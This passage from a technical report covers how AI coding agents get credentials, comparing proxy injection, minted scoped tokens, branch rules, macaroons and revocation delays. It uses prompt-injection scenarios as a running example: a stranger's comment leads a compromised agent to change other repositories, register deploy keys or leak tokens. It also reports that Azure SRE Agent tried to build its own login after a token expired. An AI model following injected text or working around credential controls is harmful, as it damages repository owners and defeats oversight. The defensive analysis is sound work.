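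The proxy forwards the push to GitHub with a valid token. GitHub treats it as an ordinary push, updates `fix-login` and replies. The proxy passes the reply back, and git reports success. GitHub's log records the account that owns the token but not the sandbox that made the push, so an investigator needs the broker's log to identify the sandbox.

### What Azure's placeholders add

A placeholder like `proxy-managed` grants no access by itself. It keeps tools from reporting a missing credential, and Docker's proxy adds the real one to requests for the right websites, whatever the variable contains. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* explains that requests using custom secrets in its cloud sandboxes don't need a placeholder. In effect, every process in the sandbox can use the credential, including a package's install script.

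Microsoft made the placeholders in Azure SRE Agent carry the permission. Tools such as `git` and Azure's command-line program request a login in their usual way and receive an opaque handle. The handle has four restrictions:

- It works only during the tool call that requested it, so a handle for one `git push` is no use later in the session.
- It works only for the authorised destination. The proxy will not exchange a handle for one repository in a request to another repository or to a public gist, GitHub's service for sharing snippets of text.
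- It covers only the approved operation. A handle for pushing one branch does not give administrative rights over the repository.
- It works once.

If a request passes these checks, the proxy adds a short-lived credential to it. "Once" presumably means one push, since a push takes more than one request.

These restrictions limit what hostile code running alongside the tool can do. Git can run a script from the repository before each push. A malicious script would run during the right tool call and might obtain the handle. It could then push something unwanted to `fix-login`, but it couldn't touch the other 199 repositories or save the handle for later. Microsoft's design is harder to build than Docker's because the proxy has to match each request to the purpose of a tool call. Docker's needs only a list of websites and a header for each.

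### Gaps in the documented protections

Docker's list for GitHub includes `github.com`, `api.github.com` and `gist.github.com`. Docker also suggests a convenient setup in which its proxy runs GitHub's command-line tool on the host and uses whatever token the developer is already logged in with. In the coding agent's case, that token can write to 200 repositories. A compromised agent could no longer steal the token, but it could still carry out the stranger's request to change the company's other repositories through the proxy, unless another rule blocked it.

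Docker's claim that real credentials stay on the host also has an exception. OAuth is a standard way for a user to authorise a program without giving it a password; the program receives a token instead. Docker normally completes this exchange on the host and gives the sandbox a placeholder. A kit can opt out with a setting called `OAuth passthrough`, which sends the real token into the sandbox. Docker acknowledges that this reduces isolation, but still states in its OAuth summary on the same page that the token never enters the sandbox, so anyone who installs a third-party kit should look for that setting.

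Instead of storing a secret, the developer can give Docker a command that fetches it. Docker runs that command on the host, outside the sandbox, so it advises keeping the command's program and configuration out of any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could replace the program, and the host would run the replacement with the developer's permissions.

In October 2025, Anthropic said its git proxy checked, for example, that a push went only to the configured branch. In July 2026, its documentation still limited pushes to the session's working branch. By November, Anthropic described a proxy that does not restrict which branches a push can update, and it referred users to GitHub's branch protection rules instead. A team that relied on the earlier description and has no such rules may be letting its agent push straight to the main branch.

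Other checks in the proxy are strict, which makes it less convenient to use. It refuses GitHub API requests for any repository that the user hasn't attached to the session. Anthropic also blocks GitHub's GraphQL API entirely, probably because every query goes to the same address, with the repository's name in the body. As a result, common commands such as `gh pr` and `gh issue` don't work, and Claude has to use an older API that puts the repository's name in the address.

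These protections depend on who hosts the session. Anthropic keeps GitHub credentials out of the virtual machines it hosts, but a company that runs cloud sessions on its own machines has to supply git credentials itself. The company can create a new credential for each session or opt in to Anthropic's proxy.

Two documents give different accounts of how Managed Agents, Anthropic's other hosted service, handles a repository's access token. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes using the token to clone the repository as the sandbox starts, then wiring it "into the local git remote". Git keeps a remote's address in a plain text file inside the repository. If the token is part of that address, any command in the sandbox can read it, even though the agent never has to handle it. *Managed Agents*, a reference file for developers that a third-party package redistributes, instead describes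 a git proxy on Anthropic's side that adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. It states that the token is never inside the container.

The two accounts may describe different versions of the service, or the first may be loosely worded. The proxy better fits Anthropic's stated aim of making tokens unreachable from the sandbox. A customer can check a session by having the agent print the repository's git configuration and looking for the token. A test token is preferable, because any token in the configuration will appear in the conversation.

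Opening a pull request in Managed Agents requires a second credential. The agent pushes its branch with git but creates the pull request through GitHub's MCP server, using a credential from a vault. The agent's definition contains the server's address but no token, as the example in Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* shows.

### Minting or injection as the default

Hartman recommends minting wherever a service supports it, and reserves the proxy for services that can't check whether a token belongs to its sender. Several products from 2026 use injection instead. OpenAI puts a placeholder in the sandboxes it runs, and a network proxy replaces it with the real credential in requests to approved hosts. Anthropic does the same for the command-line tools in Managed Agents, according to *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Docker, Google's Gemini agents and E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, also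 inject credentials.

The disagreement arises partly from different circumstances. These companies control the sandbox's network and can add a proxy to it fairly easily. Their customers also bring ordinary API keys for services such as Notion and Sentry, and many services can't exchange such a key for a short-lived token. Hartman is also thinking of companies that run thousands of agents, where a proxy on every call could become a bottleneck.

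**Latency.** Hartman rates the delay from a proxy as high, because every call makes two hops, and the delay from minting as low, because the agent contacts the broker once per token. Neither rating is based on measurements. A coding agent spends seconds waiting for the model on each turn, so an extra hop through a proxy on the same machine is unlikely to be noticeable. The high rating makes more sense for an agent that makes thousands of small calls through a distant broker.

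Hartman's own advice also reduces minting's advantage. The draft recommends blocking direct traffic between agents and the services the broker covers, because a compromised agent may try to avoid the broker. But with minting, the agent is supposed to call those services directly. One remedy in the draft is a relay beside each agent that checks the agent's tokens before forwarding a request, which puts a proxy back in the path of every call.

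Minting works only if the service can issue short-lived tokens. Hartman lists ways to do this at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub, along with a general OAuth exchange. Injection doesn't work for every API, although the draft says it does. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* lists two kinds of program that can fail when given a placeholder instead of the real key. Some check the key's format at startup and may reject the placeholder. Others never send the key. Amazon's cloud tools, for example, use the secret key to compute a signature for each request, which Amazon's servers check. If a tool signs with a placeholder, the signature is invalid, and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace.

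Interception can also break programs that carry their own list of trusted certificate issuers, because they may reject the proxy's certificate. In July, Anthropic warned that some package managers, including Bun, did not work properly behind its security proxy. E2B's proxy adds secrets only to encrypted requests, according to E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests*. This limit is sensible because a secret in an unencrypted request could be read in transit.

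Setup may also need a credential before the broker is available. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the setup script runs before the session connects to the proxy that adds users' API keys, so the script can't use those keys to download private packages. Docker instead lets a kit declare a credential for installation only, and its proxy stops adding that credential before the agent starts.

**Exposure.** The case for injection is that an agent can't leak a credential it doesn't have. Limits on outbound traffic don't protect a minted token very well because, as Microsoft points out, the agent often needs access to the same places a thief would send a credential. For example, a coding agent needs access to GitHub, where it can post the token in a public comment. Giving the token a short lifetime helps, but an attacker who is expecting it can have a program ready to use it within seconds.

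Minting is useful because the service itself enforces the token's limits. If the broker mints a token for one repository, GitHub will refuse to let it change any of the other 199, however the request is worded or routed. With a broad token behind a proxy, that protection depends on the proxy's checks, and a proxy that looks only at the website's name provides none. A minted token is therefore safer against the attack in the stranger's comment, even if it could leak and the broad token couldn't.

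An operator can get both advantages by minting a narrow, short-lived token and injecting it at the boundary. Microsoft's proxy works roughly this way, injecting a short-lived credential. The combination seems the best default for the coding agent's GitHub access. Plain injection is good enough for the language model key, which the harness sends unchanged in a header. If the staging cloud is Amazon's, its key needs different treatment because the tools have to sign their own requests. The broker can mint temporary keys and hand them to the agent, or the operator can build a proxy that computes the signatures.

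Other designs are still appearing, and the terms are not settled. In a July 2026 Internet-Draft, Sweeney uses "credential wrapping" for a method that hides OAuth tokens from agents, but Hartman uses it for the third model, in which the agent receives the real key.

### Secrets that come back to the sandbox

A proxy that adds credentials to outgoing requests does not remove secrets from the replies. Anthropic warns that if a program uses a stored secret to fetch a session token, as some OAuth logins do, the new token arrives in the sandbox unchanged. It advises developers to make that exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

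The proxy can also put the secret in the wrong place. Anthropic's vaults can replace a placeholder in a request's headers, its body or both. The body is riskier because an agent often fills it with text it is working on. Suppose an agent has a placeholder for a Notion key and follows an injected instruction to create a Notion page containing that placeholder. The request goes to an approved host, so the proxy replaces the placeholder in the page's text with the real key. The agent and anyone else with access to the page can then read the key. Turning off replacement in the body prevents this, and Anthropic recommends doing so for most services, but the default is to replace placeholders in both places. Docker's custom secrets avoid the problem because the proxy substitutes them only in headers.

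Many secrets are outside the broker's control. Repositories, configuration files and logs contain passwords that people left there, and an agent finds them while doing its job. During one investigation, Azure SRE Agent found a credential that somebody had committed to a customer's repository. It quoted the credential in its investigation summary and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it. Nobody would think to clean either place when replacing a leaked credential. Microsoft found that the secret had also spread to sub-agents, the helper agents that take on parts of a task.

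In response, Microsoft is internally testing a filter that inspects the output of tools and removes sensitive values before the model sees them. The filter would probably have caught the credential in the customer's repository if it was in a familiar format. It is only a partial remedy, because it can remove only the secrets it recognises. A password in an ordinary sentence may look like any other word, and a compromised agent can have a script reverse or encode a secret before printing it. The original secret also stays in the sandbox, where a malicious package can read it without involving the model.

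An agent can also obtain a real credential by running a legitimate command. Some Azure management commands return keys or connection strings, which contain everything a program needs to log in to a database. An agent permitted to run such a command can start with a single-use placeholder and end up with a key that works for months.

GitHub allows something similar without revealing any secret. A user with administrative rights over a repository can register a deploy key, an SSH key that gives access to that repository. A compromised agent could create a key pair in the sandbox, register the public key through the proxy and send the private key to an attacker. The attacker would then have lasting access, even though the broker's token never left the host. A proxy that adds the developer's own token to every request to `api.github.com` would let the registration through, whereas Azure's handle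 for pushing one branch doesn't cover it.

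## Narrowing what a credential permits

A compromised agent can register a deploy key only if the token used for its requests has administrative rights to the repository. An agent doesn't need those rights to fix a bug. If the broker uses a token without them, GitHub will reject the registration even when the proxy lets the request through.

A credential's scope is the set of resource and operation pairs it permits, such as "push to repository A" or "read issues in repository B". Pairs are necessary because an agent may need to push to one repository but only read another. Separate lists of repositories and operations would let it push to both.

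### The intersection rule

An agent should have a permission only if its user has that permission, the agent's role allows it and the current task needs it. If U, R and T are the sets of pairs that meet these conditions, the credential's scope should be their intersection:

scope = U ∩ R ∩ T

Leaving out any of the sets opens a different gap. Without U, an intern could get an agent to change a repository that the intern isn't allowed to change. The agent would be a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Without R, an agent built to review code could also deploy it whenever an administrator ran the agent. Without T, the agent fixing one bug would keep write access to all 200 repositories.

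Most services compute only part of this intersection. On AWS, a program can get temporary credentials by assuming a role, an identity with its own permissions, and can attach a session policy to the request. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the session can then do only what both the role's policy and the session policy permit. In AWS's example, the role may list, read, write and delete files in a storage area called `productionapp`, but the session can't delete them because the session policy leaves out deletion.

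When a caller assumes an AWS role, the role's policy and the session policy together limit what the session may do. AWS does not consider the caller's own permissions. A developer who can only read certain files can therefore overwrite them by assuming a role, if both policies allow it. A broker that assumes roles for many users has to write each user's limits into the session policy.

GitHub's equivalent is the installation token. A GitHub App is an integration with its own identity, which an organisation installs on some or all of its repositories. To get a token, the broker signs a request with the app's private key and lists the repositories and permissions the token should cover. GitHub will not issue a token that exceeds what the organisation granted the app. Both lists are optional, but a broker that omits them gets a token for every repository in the installation with all the app's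 permissions. The permissions apply to every repository on the list, so an agent that has to push to one private repository and only read another needs two tokens.

OAuth token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, is more general. A program presents a token it already has and requests a different one, perhaps with a smaller scope or for another service. The request can include one token for the user and another for the agent, so the server can work out U and R. But the standard lets the server decide how much the new token permits. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) rates token exchange as only partly ensuring that authority narrows.

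### From 200 repositories to one

Suppose the company creates a GitHub App for its coding agents and installs it on all 200 repositories. When the developer assigns the bug, the broker first checks that the developer can push to the repository concerned. It then sends GitHub a request with this body:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["web-shop"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write",
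    "issues": "read"
  }
}
```

The resulting token lets the agent read the issue, push its fix and open a pull request. If the agent obeys the stranger's comment and tries to change the other 199 repositories, GitHub rejects the requests. The agent can't register a deploy key either, because that requires the `administration` permission.

The request also omits `workflows`, the permission to edit the files that define the commands GitHub runs automatically, for example after a push. Those commands often have access to the repository's stored secrets. In GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the template for updating code and opening a pull request includes this permission. GitHub suggests removing it if the user doesn't need it, but people in a hurry tend to accept a template as it is. Leaving out `workflows` is only partial protection, because an existing workflow may run a test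 script from the repository, which the agent can change.

### Where GitHub's scopes run out

GitHub can't limit a token to a single branch, such as `fix-login`. The request for an installation token has no field for branches, and there is no branch permission for fine-grained personal access tokens, which a user can restrict to particular repositories. An agent with write access to `contents` can push to any branch that the repository's rules allow, which may include the main branch.

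Branch rules can limit which branches a credential can change. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that an organisation can let only certain people, teams or apps push to branches whose names match a pattern. Administrators are exempt by default. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that a ruleset can also restrict who creates, updates or deletes matching branches. The company could have its agents work on branches whose names start with `agent/`, apply a ruleset to all other branches and let only its human teams bypass it.

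This confines agents to a shared set of branches, so a compromised agent could still overwrite another agent's work. A separate ruleset for each task would prevent that, but the broker would need permission to edit repository rules, and anyone who took over the broker could then remove the protection from `main`. On some plans, rulesets can also block changes to particular file paths, which would be a good way to protect the scripts that workflows run.

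A git proxy can restrict an agent to one branch, as Anthropic described in October 2025 for Claude Code's cloud sessions. But an agent can also try to write a file through GitHub's API, as in NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*. Such a request can include a branch name in its body, so a proxy that checks branch names only in pushes would miss it.

Other services have the same problem. In Hartman's example form, the agent asks to post in one Slack channel, but the scope it requests, `channels:write`, names no channel. If the broker mints a token with that scope, the limit to one channel exists only on the form. Unless a proxy enforces that limit, the agent can do more than the policy approved.

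### The agent's own account or the developer's

Branch rules can restrict the agent only if GitHub can distinguish it from the developer. An agent that uses the developer's personal token has the developer's identity, so a rule that lets the developer push to `main` lets the agent do so too.

The advantage of a borrowed identity is that it supplies U automatically. A personal token never permits more than its owner may do, and it stops working on a resource when the owner loses access. But each user can create only 50 fine-grained tokens, by filling in a web form, which rules out a new token for each task. Fine-grained tokens also lack some features, such as access to GitHub's package registry, so developers who need them have to use the older "classic" tokens, which can reach every repository their owner can. GitHub recommends using a GitHub App instead for organisations and for long-lived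 integrations.

With a dedicated identity, the broker can mint tokens on demand, the organisation can write rules for the agent alone, and the log names the agent. But an installation token has no connection to the user's rights, so the broker has to check them. (A GitHub App can also obtain tokens that act for a user, and those permit only what both the user and the app may do.)

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. But if an agent opens one under its own identity, the developer who directed the agent can approve it, and code can reach the main branch without a second person looking at it. Requiring two approvals prevents this. Even with the extra work, a dedicated identity seems the better choice for a coding agent, because without it the company can't give the agent fewer rights on a branch than the developer has.

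### Who chooses the scope

Administrators already maintain lists from which a broker can work out U and R. T is harder because it changes with every task. There are several ways to settle it:

- A fixed role avoids the question. The agent gets everything its role allows, on the evidence of its job description alone.
- With a task template, an administrator decides in advance that "fix a bug" means the three permissions above on one repository, and the ticket supplies the repository's name.
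- A model can read the task description and propose a scope, from which a policy removes anything the user or role may not have.
- The agent can start with very little and request more as it works. In Hartman's design, the policy component can grant less than the agent requests. It approves low-risk requests automatically and sends others to a person, with refusal as the default after five minutes. Destructive requests also require the approver to pass a second login check.

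The agent's justification shouldn't count as evidence under any of these methods, because a compromised agent can give the same reason as an honest one. Hartman's policy component doesn't use the reason, but the person who reviews an escalated request sees it. A persuasive reason could therefore influence the reviewer on the requests that were too risky to approve automatically under the rules. It would be safer to show the reviewer the user's original instruction and the exact permission requested, and to keep the agent's explanation for investigators.

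The original instruction is good evidence of the scope a task needs because the user wrote it before the agent had read anything from a stranger. In the running example, the developer's request names the repository. The issue's comments should not influence the scope, since anyone can post one. If another model assigns the work and has read those comments, an attacker may have shaped the scope it declares.

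### A test of per-task scoping

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of a model choosing the scope. Noyan used an imaginary company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The system grants a permission only if the department's maximum set of permissions includes it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the combination. The classifier is a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 task descriptions in about 14 minutes and tested it on another 100.

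Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions scores 31. The results show how much of that total each arrangement removed and how often it withheld something a task needed:

| What sets the scope | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
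| Ceiling, classifier and forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% figure is less impressive than it looks. The score rises even when the permissions removed are ones the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it is an agent with every permission in the company. Measured from the department ceiling, which is a fairer baseline, the classifier still removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure. By Noyan's figures, the classifier alone left each task with permissions worth about 4.9 points on average, of which only 0.53 were unnecessary.

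The 23% matters more to anyone considering using this. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that deployment would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, to average at least 0.90 over the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger Anthropic model tested for comparison, withheld needed permissions less often (11% of tasks at its main setting), but its precision there was 0.842. With 100 test tasks, a measured 23% is compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 32%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the failure.

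The rules against combining certain permissions in one task, such as reading a database and making web requests, had no effect because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier and applied the rules to the department ceilings. They cut three departments' exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan sensibly concludes that such a rule should take effect when an agent tries to use the second permission, but didn't test that version.

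Some of the remaining errors resemble GitHub's branch problem. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the weighted excess. Noyan argues that this one permission covers both harmless and sensitive data, and that splitting it would help more than improving the classifier.

The experiment shows that a cheap model can make useful predictions from honest task descriptions, but it did not test descriptions written to trick the classifier into granting too much. A language model generated the tasks, and all of them were legitimate. Noyan expects that the classifier would grant too much if an attacker poisoned the description. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it may partly have memorised what each department usually needs.

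### When the task needs more than anyone predicted

One objection to narrow scopes is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. Artis (2026) argues in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* that the same agent can take a different path each time it does the same task, so a credential scoped before deployment will be either too narrow or too broad. Noyan's 23% supports this. If nearly a quarter of tasks stall, people will get tired of the interruptions and widen the scopes, and the company may end up with broad tokens again.

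Artis proposes issuing credentials when the task starts. The orchestrator, the program that assigns work to agents, declares what the task needs, and the broker checks this against a fixed limit on the application's permissions. The agent can renew its credential a limited number of times, but never with a wider scope. This solves the timing problem but doesn't explain how the orchestrator knows what to declare, and Artis reports no measurements of how often its declarations are correct.

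The objection is stronger for some agents than for others, because an agent's steps can be hard to predict even when the resources it needs are not. A coding agent may run many different commands in any order, but most bug fixes change one repository, and the developer usually knows which one, so a template should work well. An assistant that moves between a person's email, files and calendar is much harder to scope in advance, and it will probably have to request access on demand.

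The coding agent will sometimes find that the bug is in a shared library in another repository. It should then be able to request access to that repository, for this task only, from someone or something outside its process. The broker can grant read access more readily than write access, though a compromised agent may leak what it reads. The company can log refusals and add a permission to the template when legitimate tasks keep needing it. This grants much less access than giving every agent the broad token because a few tasks failed.

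### Passing authority along a chain of agents

Agents often delegate parts of a task to sub-agents. If the coding agent asks a sub-agent to summarise the issue, the sub-agent needs to read issues but not to push code. Each agent should be able to pass on less authority than it has, but never more. This narrowing is called attenuation.

The classic example is the macaroon, a kind of token that Birgisson, Politz, Erlingsson and colleagues introduced in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code. The issuer has a key k, and gives the first agent an identifier and the code s₀. The agent can narrow the token by adding a caveat c₁, such as "only issues", and computing a new code. The next agent can add a caveat c₂:

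s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

The first agent passes on the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but keeps s₀. The sub-agent can't remove c₁, because the token without it would need s₀, which can't be worked out from s₁. The checker starts from k, repeats the calculation, compares the final code and confirms that every caveat holds. It must also reject a token containing any caveat it doesn't understand, since ignoring one would widen the token. Nothing forces an agent to add a caveat, so a careless or compromised agent can hand its whole token to a sub-agent. GitHub doesn't accept macaroons, so in the running example the broker would check the macaroon and then use a GitHub token of its own.

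Dantuluri and Sundi built a small broker on this principle, in about 160 lines of Python. The broker issues a new token at each hop instead of letting agents narrow tokens themselves. It ties each token to the receiving agent's workload identity, which the platform attests for a running program. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model.

In the baseline system, every agent shares one broad token and the model decides what is allowed. The baseline failed against all four attacks tested: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent exceeding its task and a compromised sub-agent. The broker blocked all four, as well as 11 attacks on its own design, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 under the baseline and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

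The contrast is real, but the experiment's design largely guaranteed it. The sub-agents' tasks covered about 1.5 actions on average, and the broker enforced those limits correctly. That tests the code, but not whether anyone could define real tasks so narrowly. Random forgeries are also a weak test of HMAC, which should reject practically all of them. The claim that the broker blocks confused deputies holds only for requests outside the delegated scope, so a harmful push to the permitted repository would still go through. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, not counting the network hop that a separate broker would add.

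The evaluation used no live model and assumed that attackers couldn't break the cryptography or compromise the broker or the identity system. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. Their survey of existing software is easier to check. They ran the attacks on LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, using a scripted agent, and inspected the code of two other toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three limited what a hijacked agent could pass on or do. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules did better because they tie each token to one server, but they don't narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next.

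Dantuluri and Sundi also tested what happens when their assumption about identity fails. They gave the attacker a stolen token and the ability to present the victim's workload identity, and the broker accepted the token.

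## How long a credential lasts and who can use it

The broker in that test accepted the stolen token because it was still valid and the attacker could impersonate the agent it belonged to. An operator can limit how long a stolen token works by giving tokens a short lifetime, and can limit who can use one by tying it to a private key or a particular program.

### What a short lifetime buys

A credential's time to live (TTL) is how long it stays valid after the issuer creates it. A short TTL helps more against an attacker who has only a copy of the credential than against one who still controls the agent and can use it to request new credentials.

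Suppose a malicious package copies a token to an outside server and then loses its foothold in the sandbox. The thief can use the copy until it expires or until someone's attempt to revoke it takes effect. Let T be the TTL and D the time from the theft until revocation takes effect. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, the thief can use the token for an average of:

- T/2, if D is at least T
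- D − D²/(2T), if D is less than T

If a 60-minute token is stolen at a random point in its lifetime and revocation takes effect 20 minutes later, the thief can use it for 16.7 minutes on average, compared with 30 without revocation. Two thirds of the time, the token has more than 20 minutes left, so the thief gets the full 20. Otherwise it expires first, after 10 minutes on average. A 5-minute token gives the thief 2.5 minutes on average, and revoking it 20 minutes after the theft makes no difference because it has already expired.

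| TTL | Average use without revocation | Average use with revocation after 20 minutes | Calls in that time, at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 16.7 minutes | 10,000 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 4,500 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1,500 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 |

Assuming that the theft happens at a random moment is optimistic, because a program that waits in the sandbox can copy each token as it arrives and get nearly the whole TTL. At ten calls a second, a full minute allows 600 calls, or three for each of the company's 200 repositories, if the token covers them all and GitHub's rate limits don't block any calls. A short TTL therefore does little against harm that takes only a few calls, such as deleting a branch. It helps most when nobody notices the theft, or when a copy turns up in a log or a backup weeks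 later.

An attacker who still controls the agent can have it request another token. The attacker's access lasts for the whole compromise plus up to one TTL, because the agent may obtain a fresh token just before the compromise ends. If a compromise lasts six hours, cutting the TTL from 60 minutes to 5 reduces the maximum duration of access from seven hours to six hours and five minutes.

The service may also set a minimum TTL. In Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, the broker gives an agent an AWS session token that expires after 60 seconds. But according to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, the shortest role session a program can request is 15 minutes. AWS policies can test the current time, so a broker could get closer to 60 seconds by attaching a session policy that permits nothing after a set time.

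### Renewal and refresh tokens

In Hartman's draft, the broker keeps a lease for each token that records when the token expires. Leases are non-renewable by default, so the agent can't extend an old token. It has to identify itself again and submit a new request, which the policy component evaluates from the start.

Repeating the check at each renewal helps only if something it examines has changed. A compromised agent can request the same permission on the same repository as an uncompromised one, and the broker will approve it every five minutes. One way to stop these renewals is to set a time limit for the whole task, such as two hours for a bug fix, after which the developer has to confirm that the work is still going on. Artis's cap on the number of renewals works in much the same way.

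The broker can also withdraw access in response to certain events. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists suitable triggers, including the end of the task, a change of model or prompt, a leaked credential, unusual calls and a detected injection. The coding agent's task naturally ends when it opens the pull request. If a reviewer asks for changes, the developer can start a new task with a new token.

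Giving an agent short-lived access tokens does little good if its sandbox also holds a refresh token. OAuth services often issue one with the access token so that a program can get new access tokens without another user login. According to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*, a GitHub App can use user access tokens that expire after eight hours, but the refresh token issued with each one lasts six months. Each refresh also produces a new refresh token, so a thief who keeps refreshing can keep access with no fixed end date. Some services also require the app's own secret for a refresh, but an agent that refreshes its own tokens has that secret too.

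GitHub accepts each refresh token only once. If a thief uses a stolen token first, the real agent's next refresh fails. That failure is a useful warning if someone recognises it as more than an ordinary login problem.

Anything else that can produce new tokens belongs outside the sandbox for the same reason. GitHub's software library for apps requests a new installation token whenever the old one expires. This is convenient, but it requires the app's private key, which has no expiry date. Developers are probably most tempted to leave such a key within an agent's reach when the agent runs for weeks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that an agent's cached credential may keep working well after its user expected it to stop.

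### Why revocation can take time

Revoking a token takes effect only when the service that receives it detects the revocation. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed records that include their permissions and expiry time. According to ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a service that receives a JWT issued by Entra ID, Microsoft's login system, normally checks the signature against the issuer's public key and reads the permissions and expiry from the token, without contacting Entra ID. If an administrator disables the account, the service keeps accepting the token until it expires.

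*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) says that a token is extremely hard, or even impossible, to revoke if a service can validate it entirely offline. The service can instead check each token with the issuer, or the issuer can use five-minute tokens and refuse the next refresh to revoke access, but both approaches delay legitimate work.

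In April 2026, GitHub (2026) began moving installation tokens to what it calls a stateless format, to issue them faster and make its API more reliable. A service can use stateless tokens without slowing revocation if it keeps a list of revoked tokens, but a team that depends on revocation should measure how long a revoked token keeps working.

Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. In ten trials, the deleted keys kept working for nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, apparently because the deletion reached some of Google's servers later than others. A thief can therefore keep retrying until a request reaches a server that still accepts the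 key.

When users deleted a key, Google told them it could no longer make requests. Google's service account keys stopped working about 5 seconds after deletion, and a newer type of key for its Gemini models after about a minute, so the company's size didn't make the long delay unavoidable. Google at first declined to fix the delay, then reopened Leon's report on 22 May as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now. Leon advised treating deletion as a 30-minute operation. At the median delay, the developer in the earlier calculation would have only four of the 20 minutes to notice the theft and delete the key.

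Microsoft has tried to shorten the lag by having Entra ID notify participating services when, for example, an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions. The services then reject the account's tokens even if they haven't expired. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company first experimented with shorter token lifetimes, but that they made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks". Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. It has since extended the system to Azure DevOps, its code-hosting service, where a disabled user could previously keep access for up to an hour.

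In return, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the default one hour. It says the change doesn't affect security, but that is true only if something triggers a revocation. The events that trigger one concern users' accounts, such as a changed password or a high risk score, and an agent that follows an injected comment may cause none of them. If a 28-hour token is stolen at a random moment, nobody notices, and no location rule blocks the thief, the token stays usable for 14 hours on average. The longer lifetime is reasonable for a person's email, but a coding agent should have both short tokens and prompt revocation.

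Hartman's draft lets the broker revoke a token's lease immediately if it detects suspicious behaviour. But according to the draft, a service that caches its decisions will keep accepting a minted token for a while. Credential injection avoids this delay because once the broker stops adding the credential, the next request from the sandbox reaches GitHub without it, whatever GitHub's servers have cached.

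Revoking a token may not end the access an agent gained with it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that the agent may already have used the token to create another credential or to put a job in a remote queue. In their main example, the agent's process has exited and its token is no longer valid, but a queued job can still act. Leon notes that another researcher found that deleted AWS keys worked for four more seconds, which was long enough to create new ones.

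The proposed remedy is a barrier at each service that refuses new actions that depend on the withdrawn authority, even if the agent scheduled them earlier. If a service can't confirm that its barrier is in place, the system reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success. In simulated tests, cancellation alone didn't stop a scheduled action, but adding the barrier did. The tests used no real providers, and a GitHub or Slack customer can't install such a barrier. A broker can at least track the credentials it issued for each task and revoke them together.

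### When a token expires in the middle of a task

Spacelift's *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* describes a common problem with short-lived credentials, which can expire before a job finishes. Spacelift runs changes to companies' cloud infrastructure, and its servers can get AWS credentials by using one role to assume another. AWS limits such sessions to one hour, so longer jobs can fail partway through. Spacelift recommends that the machine running the job assume the role itself, which allows sessions of up to 12 hours. This makes long jobs more reliable but leaves a longer-lived credential on the machine that runs the job's code.

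GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* states that nobody can restore an expired or revoked token, so the user or program has to create a new one. A `git push` that fails for this reason is normally safe to repeat with a new token, because git sends the same commits again. For other work, the harness should find out which steps succeeded before it repeats any. If a script is meant to create ten cloud servers and its token expires after the sixth, running it again from the start could create six duplicates.

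An expired GitHub token led Azure SRE Agent to try to build its own login, so the error message for an expired credential should state that it has expired and that only the broker can replace it.

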